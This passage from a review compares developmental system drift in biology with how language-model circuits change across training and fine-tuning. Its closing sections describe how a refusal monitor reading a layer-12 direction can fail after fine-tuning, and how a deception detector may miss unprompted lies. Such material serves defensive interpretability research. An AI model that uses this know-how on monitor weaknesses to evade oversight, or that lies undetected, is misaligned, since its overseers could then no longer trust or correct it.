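Their main evidence is that differences between systems are often systematic. They argue that these differences should look like random errors if all systems were converging on one best representation. Many animals have specialised abilities that suit their way of life. The Bogong moth, for example, has neurons that help it navigate by the stars. Artificial networks that classify images tend to rely on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. The networks that resemble human brains have mostly learned from photographs that people took, often sorted into categories that people named. Researchers may therefore have mistaken a cluster of systems with a human-like Umwelt for a universal pattern.

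A supporter of convergence could reply that a bee is a poor counterexample, because the Platonic hypothesis concerns systems with enough capacity and varied data. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a larger brain and more data would give a bee human representations, but they think the question doesn't help explain the differences that exist now. They also accept that some representations, such as those of solid obstacles, may be universal.

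The Umwelt hypothesis is hard to test because almost any similarity can be attributed after the fact to shared constraints, and any difference to different ones. Researchers therefore have to say in advance which constraints matter. Bosch and colleagues propose varying architectures, objectives and data much more widely, including data from smell and echolocation, to find where the similarities stop. If very different systems still developed the same representations, that would support convergence.

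The two hypotheses make similar predictions for most current language models, which have similar designs and learn from human text. Neither easily explains the differences between random seeds. Within each task, Chughtai and colleagues' networks had the same data, design and objective, and so presumably the same Umwelt, yet they learned different representations. These differences are hard to dismiss as errors, because the networks generally solved the task almost perfectly. A simpler explanation is that many mechanisms can produce the same result, as in Schiffman and Ralph's model of gene networks. A neural network's random starting weights may be enough to determine which one it learns.

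## What has been found as one model is trained further

Continued training is the closest counterpart in neural networks to developmental system drift, because the later model inherits the earlier one's weights and usually keeps its behaviour. Changes while a network is first learning a task don't count as drift, since there is no behaviour to conserve yet. A single training run lets researchers compare a descendant only with its ancestor. To see how two descendants diverge, they have to train copies of one checkpoint separately.

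### Pythia's circuits over 300 billion tokens

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, and its developers had saved 154 checkpoints. The researchers chose four simple tasks:

- indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary described earlier
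- gendered pronouns, such as continuing a sentence about Paul with "he"
- greater-than, in which a war that began in 1732 has to end in a later year
- subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"

At each checkpoint, they used a fast approximation to estimate how much corrupting each connection would change the output. They then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

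Once a model had learned a task, its performance mostly stayed level or improved, but the attention heads responsible for it changed. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a "name mover", which copies the right name to the output, after about 4 billion tokens, but abruptly stopped doing this at about 30 billion. A "successor head" raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and helps with the greater-than task. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main successor head, but it lost this function towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 took it on.

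To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160m identifies indirect objects. It uses much the same three steps as GPT-2: detecting the repeated name, turning the name movers' attention away from it, and copying the remaining name. Induction heads carry out the first step, and larger Pythia models also use duplicate-token heads for it. In the last step, "copy suppression" heads also lower the repeated name's score.

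They measured the importance of each step as a ratio:

importance = effect of removing the step's heads / effect of removing everything that could influence the same target

The researchers identified the heads again at each checkpoint by their function, so a step of the circuit could keep a high score even if different heads carried it out. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step of the circuit. They did not shift dramatically at any point after the circuit had formed, in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

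This is the clearest case of qualitative drift in a language model, because the heads carrying out the algorithm changed while the behaviour and the algorithm stayed the same. However, the evidence about the algorithm comes from one task and one family of models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that the results could differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions. A score of 50% also means that the model may reach the answer in other ways that the three steps don't describe.

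The circuits' overall membership is harder to interpret. The number of components sometimes held steady and sometimes fluctuated considerably, with no clear pattern by task or model. Larger models had larger and more stable circuits, but the pronoun circuit could change significantly even late in training. Some of this variation is probably search error. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran a different search method three times on Pythia models, 87% to 93% of the connections specific to one token frequency appeared in only one of the three searches. Of the connections common to all frequencies, only 57% to 82% appeared in all three.

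Tigges and colleagues found that circuits became more similar to the final circuit as training went on. If the differences between checkpoints came only from search error, any two checkpoints should differ by about the same amount, so part of the change is probably real. However, some of the trend could come from the period when the models were still learning the tasks. The changes in individual heads are better evidence, because the researchers tested directly what those heads did.

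The study doesn't establish whether the heads changed by the neutral or the compensatory route. Performance on the four tasks was level, but the models were still learning other things. Head 6 of layer 4 may have become more useful for some other kind of text, so that other heads had to replace it, or another head may already have made it redundant. Researchers could test this by removing the head at successive checkpoints, as van der Jagt and colleagues did with a link in their simulated plants. If removing the head stopped affecting performance before the head lost its function, another head had already made it redundant.

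### Heads that leave a circuit, and heads that only seem to

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found a similar turnover in the induction heads of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu examined each model at up to ten checkpoints and counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the token it should copy was at least 50 times its attention to other tokens. The overlap between the heads that qualified when the circuit first formed and those that qualified at the end was only 0.29 to 0.33. In OLMo 1B, new heads qualified and all the early ones still did, but in the other two models some of the strongest early heads no longer qualified.

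Xu then removed the heads that had dropped out, to see whether the model still needed them:

| Heads removed | What they had become | Change in accuracy when the circuit formed | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three heads | Attention sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, all that dropped out | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, head 1 of layer 6 | Duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |
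| OLMoE, head 2 of layer 10 | Attention sink | Not reported | −0.3 |

An attention sink puts most of its attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. The heads that became sinks no longer contributed to induction. Head 1 of layer 6 instead became a duplicate-token head, which finds the previous occurrence of the current token. This is also a step in induction, so the head now had a different role in the same circuit. Its original attention pattern fell from 156 times the background level to about the background level, and someone who followed only that pattern would have wrongly concluded that the head had left the circuit.

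Xu describes the ability as stable and only its implementation as changing, but the ability seems to have weakened on Xu's random-token test. Removing heads earlier in training lowered accuracy by 10 points, so accuracy must then have been above 10%, whereas it was only about 4% to 5% at the end. The heads did change, as in qualitative drift, but the apparent weakening makes this a less clear case than name moving in Pythia. Xu also had only one training run of each model, and only OLMoE had heads that moved to duplicate detection.

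Some parts of a circuit hardly change during training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined OLMo-2 1B at six checkpoints between 21 billion and 4 trillion tokens, using prompts in which some labels recurred. Removing sixteen duplicate-token heads eliminated the model's preference for a recurring label at every checkpoint, so this part of the mechanism showed no sign of qualitative drift.

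In the larger 7B model, however, the effect of these heads on a related behaviour reversed. When every label in the prompt had appeared only once, removing the heads made the early model more likely to answer with a label and the trained model less likely to do so. If the behaviour itself was the same at both points in training, this would be quantitative drift like that of the worm receptor LIN-17, whose effect also reversed.

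Change can also be uneven across a network. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) bypassed one block of layers at a time in five training runs. From one checkpoint to the next, the ranking of blocks by importance stayed similar, while the large changes occurred at a minority of positions. These results suggest that a model's average rate of change could be a poor guide to how fast any one mechanism in it changes, as Jaeger's work suggests for the gap genes. They can't show drift, because the measurements don't identify circuits.

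### The persistence of shared neurons

Neurons that appear in several separately trained networks might change less as training continues. To test this, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through training). For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in another model whose activity correlated best with it over 5 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they got after randomly mixing the second model's neurons together. A neuron with a best match of 0.8 and a random match of 0.2 would score 0.6, and any neuron scoring above 0.5 counted as universal.

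The proportion of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share that stayed universal was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the early middle layers.

Removing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially. The paper also reports that removing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, had a minimal effect. This is surprising and needs confirmation before anyone treats the universal neurons as the core of the model.

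A neuron counts as persistent here if it still has a close match in another model. It could switch from responding to dates to responding to surnames and still count, provided the other model had neurons of both kinds. The study therefore suggests stability but is not evidence for or against either form of drift. A more direct test would correlate each neuron's activity at 100,000 steps with its own activity at 300,000 steps on the same text.

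### Branching from one checkpoint

Other researchers have trained copies of one checkpoint separately, which shows how far the copies diverge. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, made two copies of a checkpoint from a language model with 77 million parameters. They changed the weights of one copy by about one part in 100,000, then trained both on the same data in the same order, so any later difference between the copies came from that change.

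The result depended on when they branched the run. After another 1,000 steps, the copies compared as follows:

| | Branched at step 2,000 | Branched at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Different most likely next token | About 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Identical generated text | 0% | 75% |
| Same answer to benchmark questions | 87% | 99% |

The average loss of the two copies differed by at most 0.06, even though they disagreed about so many tokens. Many of the disagreements involved tokens to which the model gave nearly equal probabilities, so changing its first choice had little effect on the loss. Individual errors also cancelled out. On 200 questions about everyday physics, one pair of copies gave different answers to 28, yet both scored exactly 56%. Each question had two options, so each copy must have been right on 14 of those 28.

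Disturbing the optimiser had about as much effect as disturbing the weights. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the one in this study keeps running averages of past gradients. A branch therefore starts with its parent's averages as well as its weights, and restarting training from published weights alone does not continue quite the same run.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-1B, a model about 20 times larger. The copies disagreed on 2.3% of next tokens after 1,000 steps, and 64% of their generated texts were identical. In separate tests on the small model, they changed the order of the data instead, which introduced new differences at every step. The copies' losses differed by around 0.5, too much to treat their overall performance as unchanged.

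Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, also gave copies of a partly trained model different data orders. They measured disagreement by combining the copies' predictions and calculating how much better the combination did than the average copy. For example, suppose there are two copies, and one gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% while the other gives them 20% and 80%. Whichever token is right, the copies' average loss is 0.916. The combined prediction is 50% for each token, with a loss of 0.693, so the disagreement is 0.223. If the copies agreed exactly, it would be zero. The later the copies branched, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law.

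In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tiny disturbances reliably separated training runs in an early "chaotic" phase, but that this effect faded quickly. One of their measures was how much the loss rises when the weights of two networks are averaged, which is the problem Schiffman and Ralph described in hybrids. Kwok and colleagues also measured this after matching up units that might only have swapped positions, which removes one source of false differences.

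The copies in these experiments resemble the cloned populations in van der Jagt and colleagues' plant simulations. Those researchers recorded which regulatory links each population relied on, whereas the branching studies compared outputs, weights and general patterns of internal activity, without finding the circuit for any particular task. They show that the copies diverge, but not that the copies perform the same task by different mechanisms. Where the copies give different answers, the behaviour has not been conserved. The branching studies therefore don't establish either form of drift.

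Combining the two kinds of study would fill this gap, but no study discussed here has done so. Researchers could take the Pythia-160m checkpoint at about 10 billion tokens, when head 6 of layer 4 was still a name mover, and continue training five copies, each with the data in a different order. If every copy lost this name mover at about the same point, the likely cause would be something already present in the checkpoint or common to all the data. If only some copies lost it, the order of the data would matter.

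### Change after the loss has levelled off

A network's internal activity can keep changing even when it has nothing left to learn. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed this mathematically for a linear network that keeps training on a stream of examples. Many different settings of the weights let such a network perform perfectly. For example, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's changes the activity between them but not the output.

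Each training step uses only a sample of the data, so it moves the weights slightly at random. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov showed that training corrects movement away from the best settings, so it stays small, but movement among those settings builds up over time, like that of a diffusing particle. The network's activity changed more slowly for inputs it encountered more often, as experiments on the brain's smell region have also found.

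This is close to the neutral route and amounts to quantitative drift, because the same units keep working but with different strengths. *Learning continually with representational drift* counts only lasting change as representational drift, so a researcher needs more than two checkpoints to detect it. The change is lasting if the difference from the first checkpoint keeps growing, but it may be only fluctuation if the difference levels off quickly.

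There is much less evidence about language models, because developers usually stop pretraining them while the loss is still slowly falling. In the Pythia study, performance levelled off on particular tasks but not on text in general. None of the language-model studies discussed here kept training a model while its overall loss stayed constant and then examined its circuits again.

### Fine-tuning and the compensatory route

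Fine-tuning resembles the compensatory route because the developer changes one behaviour while trying to preserve others. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, built this into their experiments on Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They trained the models to reduce

loss on a target task + λ × loss on a general task

where a larger λ puts more weight on preserving the general task. They extracted circuits repeatedly during fine-tuning and measured how far each had moved from the original:

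circuit distance = Σ |effect of a connection now − its effect at the start|

The sum covers all the connections, and the researchers rescaled it to compare tasks. The circuits changed substantially on every target task. On one task, predicting gendered pronouns, the model was already correct more than 85% of the time, but fine-tuning still replaced many of the important components. The circuits also changed a lot in tests that began at 100% accuracy or left out the general task.

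The replacement of components in the pronoun task looks like qualitative drift, but circuit distance alone can't distinguish the two forms of drift. The distance is 1.2 if one connection's effect falls from 0.6 to 0 while another's rises from 0 to 0.6, and it is the same if both effects double from 0.6 to 1.2.

Attention components changed more than MLP components. Chen and colleagues attribute this to skills depending more on attention and knowledge depending more on MLPs. Measurement error could explain part of the gap, because attention circuits also varied more between two samples of the same data. In one experiment, the correlation between samples was 0.78 for attention and 0.96 for MLPs.

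They also found that a circuit changed more when it shared more components with the other task's circuit. The compensatory route predicts this, but the main results concern the task that the researchers were training. A stronger test would check whether the preserved task's circuit changes most when it overlaps most with the trained task's circuit.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good answers of its own. At peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit. Neither method changed heads according to how necessary they had been to the original model. The two methods may therefore cause different amounts of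 drift, but changes to the circuit count as drift only for old behaviours that the model did not forget.

Circuits can also change when a developer continues training a model on similar text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked the circuits that a Llama model of about a billion parameters used to recall facts during such training. Many of the original connections disappeared during the first pass through the data, and overlap with the original circuits kept falling afterwards. The model's factual performance also rose and fell over this period, so the result does not clearly fit either form of drift.

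*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a more orderly pattern when a model learns new facts. The model quickly forms a rough circuit, whose structure then settles while further training makes it more efficient. Both accounts can be true because learning a new fact is a different process from keeping an old one, and only the latter could involve drift.

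### Whether fine-tuning keeps the old mechanism

The most detailed comparison of base and fine-tuned models found that fine-tuning mostly adjusted an existing mechanism. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon a right answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the activity they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

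Fine-tuning may not create this weakness, because base models often follow hints too when tested in plain text, which both base and fine-tuned models can read. In the chat format that assistants use, most base models seldom change a right answer because they seldom give one. Fine-tuning one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to produce the behaviour in chat format.

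Gupta and colleagues could transplant weights without the adapter that stitching requires, because a base model and its descendant have matching parts. When they copied some of the base model's weights for the important heads into the fine-tuned model, its behaviour barely changed, so those weights did not account for the difference between the models.

They then compared checkpoints from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made two models more responsive to hints. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers moved each checkpoint's responsiveness 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. In one model, some random sets of layers had a similar effect, but those sets included a layer with an important head. Random sets that avoided such layers moved responsiveness less than 30% of the way.

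So fine-tuning kept the old mechanism but changed when and how strongly it acted. This is a quantitative change but not quantitative drift, because the behaviour also changed. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier studies, including three from 2024 by Prakash, Jain, Lee and their respective colleagues, often found that fine-tuning strengthens, wraps or bypasses existing mechanisms. A bypass could be qualitative drift if the behaviour stayed the same.

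Other studies count the parts that a base model's circuit shares with its descendant's. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examined anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models shared 64% to 66% of their most important connections. Within a single model, the circuits for high and low numbers shared 66% to 71%. Fine-tuning therefore changed the circuit little more than switching between high and low numbers did, and the study found no strong sign of qualitative drift.

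At the level of individual neurons, the overlap is much lower. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected 200 neurons for each task in the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. The number that appeared in both was:

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | 17 | 28 |
| Naming capital cities | 29 | 58 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 39 | 24 |

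The important neurons stayed concentrated in the same layers, so the result depends heavily on the level of description. Refusal is a poor test of drift, because fine-tuning usually aims to change it. Naming capitals and making verbs agree with their subjects are better tests, since a base model can normally do both. If the fine-tuned model does these tasks as well as the base model but uses different neurons, that would be qualitative drift.

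But Li and Subramani found that the important neurons vary greatly from one prompt to the next even within one model, so the low overlap between the base and fine-tuned models (12% to 29%) may be partly due to the search method. Repeating the search on the base model alone would show how much of the difference comes from the method. Removing the important neurons found in the base model from both versions would then test whether the fine-tuned model still needs them.

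## Deciding whether a finding carries over to the next model

A researcher who has explained one model often has to decide whether the explanation holds for the next version before anyone has studied that version in detail. Biologists make the same kind of decision when they use mice to study human disease, and they have measured some of the ways it can go wrong.

### Human genes in mice

In 2008 Ben-Yang Liao and Jianzhi Zhang compared the effects of losing the same gene in people and in mice. They called a gene essential if losing it causes infertility or death before puberty. They examined 120 essential human genes whose counterparts had already been deleted in mice, and 22% of those counterparts were not essential.

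This does not mean that 22% of the mechanisms had drifted. The University of Michigan's *Study*, a news account of the work, reports that an unexpectedly large share of these genes encode proteins of the vacuole, a compartment where cells break down waste. Without these proteins, waste builds up in both species, but in mice the damage often comes after the age of reproduction. Such a gene may do the same job in both species but count as essential only in humans, which grow more slowly. The comparison also started from genes that are essential in humans, so it left out any that only mice need. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many changes occurred over a given time, which comparing a single pair of species cannot show.

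Odom and colleagues (2007) studied four proteins that control genes in the liver and have the same functions in humans and mice. They recorded which promoters each protein binds in liver cells. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. Depending on the protein, 41% to 89% of the promoters it bound in one species showed no such binding in the other.

This figure isn't a rate of drift either. A protein can bind a promoter without affecting the gene, and a gene that loses one binding protein may keep the same activity because of another. Missed detections also inflate the figure. Suppose a protein binds the same 100 promoters in humans and mice, but the experiment detects each one only 70% of the time. About 30% of the promoters found in humans would then seem to lack binding in mice, even though the binding hadn't changed.

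Lynch (2009) cites both results in *Use with caution*, a warning about animal models. Lynch accepts that many genes work similarly even in distantly related species, but argues that biologists should demonstrate this for the function they are studying. For example, flies and mice have related genes that start heart development. When experimenters put the mouse gene into flies that lacked their own version, it fully restored the activity of one target gene, partly restored another and failed to restore two more. Whether the two genes are equivalent therefore depends on which target gene the biologist is studying.

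One of Lynch's other examples is weaker. Adding the gene *Radical-fringe* to a chick embryo can trigger the ridge of tissue from which a limb grows, while mice without the gene have normal limbs. Lynch treats this as a hint of drift. But one experiment added the gene and the other removed it, and both results could occur in a single species if another gene can do the same job. Testing for drift would require making the same change in both species.

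### How much difference to expect

Species that separated long ago almost always differ somewhere, so a difference alone is not surprising. Church and Extavour (2020), in *Null hypotheses for developmental evolution*, propose asking whether two species differ more or less than expected, with the expectation serving as the null hypothesis. To form one, biologists need to estimate how long ago the species separated, how often the structure itself appears or disappears, how often the genes behind it change, and how often their experiments give wrong results.

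They recommend models in which the chance of a change depends only on a trait's present state. In the simplest one, a trait switches between two states at a rate r. If T is the total time along both branches since the species separated, the chance that they differ is

p = ½(1 − e⁻²ʳᵀ)

Suppose that r is one change per 750 million years, a figure from one of Church and Extavour's imaginary examples, and that experimenters misread the state 5% of the time in each species. The model then gives:

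| Time since the species separated | Traits that really differ | Traits that appear to differ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million years | 5% | 14% |
| 300 million years | 40% | 42% |

Differences in 14% of traits between the closer pair would not be unusual, and most of them would be errors. Between the distant pair, a match would be weak evidence that a trait had never changed, because even traits that switched constantly would match half the time.

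r is hard to estimate. In Church and Extavour's example, a beetle and one fly switch on a gene at the same stage of development, while another fly does so at a different stage. The three branches of their family tree add up to 750 million years of evolution and contain at least one change. That is compatible with a moderate rate, with a rate so high that the beetle and the first fly match only by chance, or with a rate so low that the researcher happened to find the only such change in all insects, though the last is less likely. Variation within a species can help narrow the range, since a trait that varies among individuals probably evolves more easily. Adding species would also help, because when only two are compared and they differ, nobody can tell which one changed.

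Some researchers still use "no change" as their null hypothesis. *Gene-transcription factor regulatory networks implicate primary cilia* does so when it compares turtles whose sex depends on temperature with turtles whose sex depends on genes. But it also says that finding no change across the whole network would be surprising, since the lineages separated 175 million years ago, so rejecting that hypothesis reveals little. McColgan and DiFrisco want null hypotheses that predict more divergence between more distant species, based on data from many species and a better theory of how gene networks evolve. They think biologists can develop these, but no general one exists yet.

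### What distance could mean between models

For species, time since separation provides a common scale, even though some traits change faster than others. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent. The candidates below, and the reasons for and against them, are inferences from results described in earlier sections:

| Measure of distance | Why it might work | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
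| Training steps | Every step can change the mechanism | Fine-tuning on 10 problems moved one model's behaviour almost as far as fine-tuning on 10,000 |
| Change in the weights | It measures the network directly | Large changes can cancel out, and tiny ones early in training can grow |
| Overlap in training data | Different text may favour different mechanisms | An English and a Chinese model developed similar circuits |
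| Difference in design | Some designs make certain computations easier | Changing only the random seed accounted for more of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba than changing the architecture did |

A measure of distance between models is useful here only if findings carry over less often as the distance grows. Researchers could check this by retesting the same findings in many pairs of models with known relationships and comparing the failure rate with each measure. They would need separate results for different kinds of claim, because an algorithm may persist after the attention heads that carry it out have changed. They would also need to separate fine-tuned descendants from models trained from scratch, because a change in weights has a clear meaning only when one network's training started from the other's weights.

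The right distance may depend on the finding. If a developer fine-tunes a model on code, the new model could be far from its parent in how it handles code but close in how it makes verbs agree with their subjects.

### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

Trott approaches the problem by separating the ways in which two models' mechanisms can match. There are five, which Trott calls axes of correspondence:

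| Axis | Example of a claim about several models |
|---|---|
| Functional | All of them have heads that do X |
| Positional | Those heads are about halfway through the network |
| Developmental | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relational | The heads come in the layer just after the heads that do Y |
| Configurational | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

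Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Matches on the other axes make a comparison more informative and can increase confidence in it. Induction heads, for instance, match on four of the five axes, all except the configurational one. Trott suggests that they carry over well because they operate directly on tokens rather than on a category people invented, and because spotting repeated sequences helps a model predict the next token. The same operation may also extend to more abstract patterns, which would make these heads useful for explaining more complex behaviour. Researchers can use these criteria to guess which findings will generalise before testing them.

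To try out two of the axes, Trott studied "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. If A(i, j) is the share of its attention that a head gives to token j when the model processes token i, the head's score on a text of n tokens is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

For example, a head that gives the previous token 90%, 60% and 30% of its attention over a four-token sentence scores 0.6. Trott calculated this score on ten English stories for four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds per size and 16 checkpoints per seed.

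In models of every size, the highest-scoring head began to stand out after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest scores. Larger models developed 1-back attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher scores. The curves of same-size models trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. The correlation between sizes was higher among larger models.

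The position of 1-back heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and their position varied even more across model sizes. Trott concludes that these heads are systematic "in *when* but not *where* they appear".

Any two curves that start low, rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A comparison with another kind of head would show how much of the agreement is specific to 1-back heads. Trott acknowledges that the study measured only what the heads attend to, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it did not test the functional axis. Trott chose an easy case, in which the models shared their training data and most of their design. Even here, a tool that reads one particular head would often have failed after the model was retrained from a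 new seed.

### A procedure for retesting

Instead of predicting whether a finding carries over, a researcher could run an automated circuit search on each new model. Trott replies that a theory of generalisability would still help describe how the resulting circuits differ. The approach also has practical problems, since outside researchers often have no access to a commercial model's weights, and repeated searches can find different circuits for the same mechanism.

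The following procedure combines the biologists' advice with Trott's axes. It is an inference from both, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole:

1. State the claim and its level of description.
2. Record how the two models are related.
3. Predict what should persist, and decide what result would count as a failure.
4. Retest the part of the claim that is riskiest to assume.
5. Repeat the test on more than one relative of the original model.

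Suppose a team has found that a model detects dangerous requests by layer 12 and stores the result as activity along one direction, which later layers use to decide whether to refuse. A monitor reads the same direction and alerts staff. The developer then fine-tunes the model to write better code.

The team found that the old model refuses dangerous requests, that it detects the danger before choosing its answer, and that a particular direction in layer 12 encodes the result of that detection. The monitor depends on the third claim. The developer's records show that the new model began from the old one's weights, with no merging or distillation, and that the old model already refused the same requests. The team can therefore match layer 12 in the old model to layer 12 in the new one, and treat any new mechanism for refusal as possible drift.

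Next, the team predicts that refusal and its algorithm will persist, but that the signal may have changed in strength or direction. Biology offers a loose precedent for some parts lasting longer than others. *Comparative transcriptomics of primary cells in vertebrates* reports that the activity of genes that regulate others tends to be conserved between species, while genes at the edge of the network diverge more. The Pythia results are a better guide, because the algorithm for identifying indirect objects outlasted some of the heads that carried it out. The team also decides in advance to count the monitor as having failed if it catches fewer than 90% of dangerous requests or raises a false alarm on more than 1% of harmless ones.

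The riskiest part is the direction, because it could easily have changed and an undetected change would disable the monitor. The team runs the unaltered monitor on the same requests in both models. Suppose both models refuse 98% of the dangerous requests, but the monitor catches 96% of them in the old model and only 61% in the new one. The team then fits a new monitor to layer 12 and removes the signal it reads, with random directions as a control. The possible results would suggest different explanations:

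| New monitor | Effect of removing its signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | The model stops refusing | The model uses the same information but represents it differently |
| Works | The model still refuses | Layer 12 contains the information, but refusal does not depend on it, or a backup takes over |
| Fails | Not tested | The signal has moved to another layer, or the algorithm has changed |

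In the first case, the finding about the algorithm probably still holds, and only the monitor needs replacing. In the last case, the team has to study refusal again in the new model.

Testing another relative helps to identify the cause. If the developer has also fine-tuned the old model on medical text and the monitor still works there, training on code is a likely cause of the failure. If the monitor fails there too, the direction may be fragile under fine-tuning in general. For a claim about a whole design, the relevant relatives are models trained from other seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of heads that seem to help a model interpret ambiguous words, used one Pythia-14M model and one Pythia-410M model for its main analyses, but also examined nine more seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints. Researchers can rarely test other seeds of commercial models, and Trott points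 out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones.

### How many findings to retest

A team with hundreds of findings about an old model may want to know what proportion still hold in the new one. It could draw some at random and retest them. Suppose it retests n findings and all of them hold. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the value of p for which

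(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 8 findings, p is 31%. If 31% of all the findings had failed, the team would still have had a 5% chance of drawing 8 that all held. Larger samples give tighter limits:

| Findings retested | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 31% |
| 8 | 1 | 47% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the team drew the findings at random from a much larger set. If the team retested only famous findings, such as induction heads, the result would probably be too optimistic, because those findings are famous partly for having appeared in many models.

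The findings also have to be reasonably independent. Eight findings that rely on the same few heads are likely to hold or fail together, so they provide little more information than one. The retests must be reliable too, since a weak test could pass a finding that no longer holds.

Even 59 successes would apply to only one new version. They would not show that 95% of findings will survive the next update, which might involve different data or a new design. To estimate how often findings survive updates in general, the team would have to sample versions as well as findings. If the safety of the system depends on one particular finding, the team should retest it whatever the sample shows, because a low average failure rate does not rule out that this finding has failed.

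### When unchanged behaviour is enough

Many decisions do not depend on the mechanism. If a company wants to know whether a new model summarises its reports as accurately as the old one, it can compare the summaries. Comparing behaviour is enough as long as the tests cover the kinds of input the model will receive in use. Zhang similarly still considers mice useful for research, although he thinks some neurological diseases may require a primate model.

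The mechanism matters when someone plans to intervene in it. *One Disorder, Two Brains*, a review of mouse models of epilepsy, reports that harmful variants of *GRIN2D*, a gene for part of a brain receptor, cause seizures in both people and mice. Ketamine, which acts on this type of receptor, suppresses the seizures in people but causes seizures in the mice. The review cautions that differences between the experiments may explain part of this. Still, a doctor who knew only that both species had seizures could not have predicted the drug's opposite effects. Similarly, two models may refuse the same requests but respond differently when a developer removes a component or adds a direction to their internal activity.

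The mechanism also needs rechecking when a researcher uses it to predict how a model will respond to untested inputs, such as disguised dangerous requests. Both models' refusals of ordinary requests provide no evidence about such inputs.

After every update to a model, even light fine-tuning, the developer needs to retest any detector that reads the model's internal activations, because behavioural tests cannot reveal that the detector has stopped working. The developer has to run the detector on examples of the behaviour it should catch and on harmless examples, to measure its misses and false alarms.

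Deciding whether a finding carries over is hardest for rare behaviours. If a deception detector raises no alarms on a new model, the model may be honest or the detector may be broken. The developer can instruct the model to lie and check whether the detector flags the lies. But instructed and unprompted lies may come from different mechanisms, so a detector could pass this test and still miss unprompted lies.
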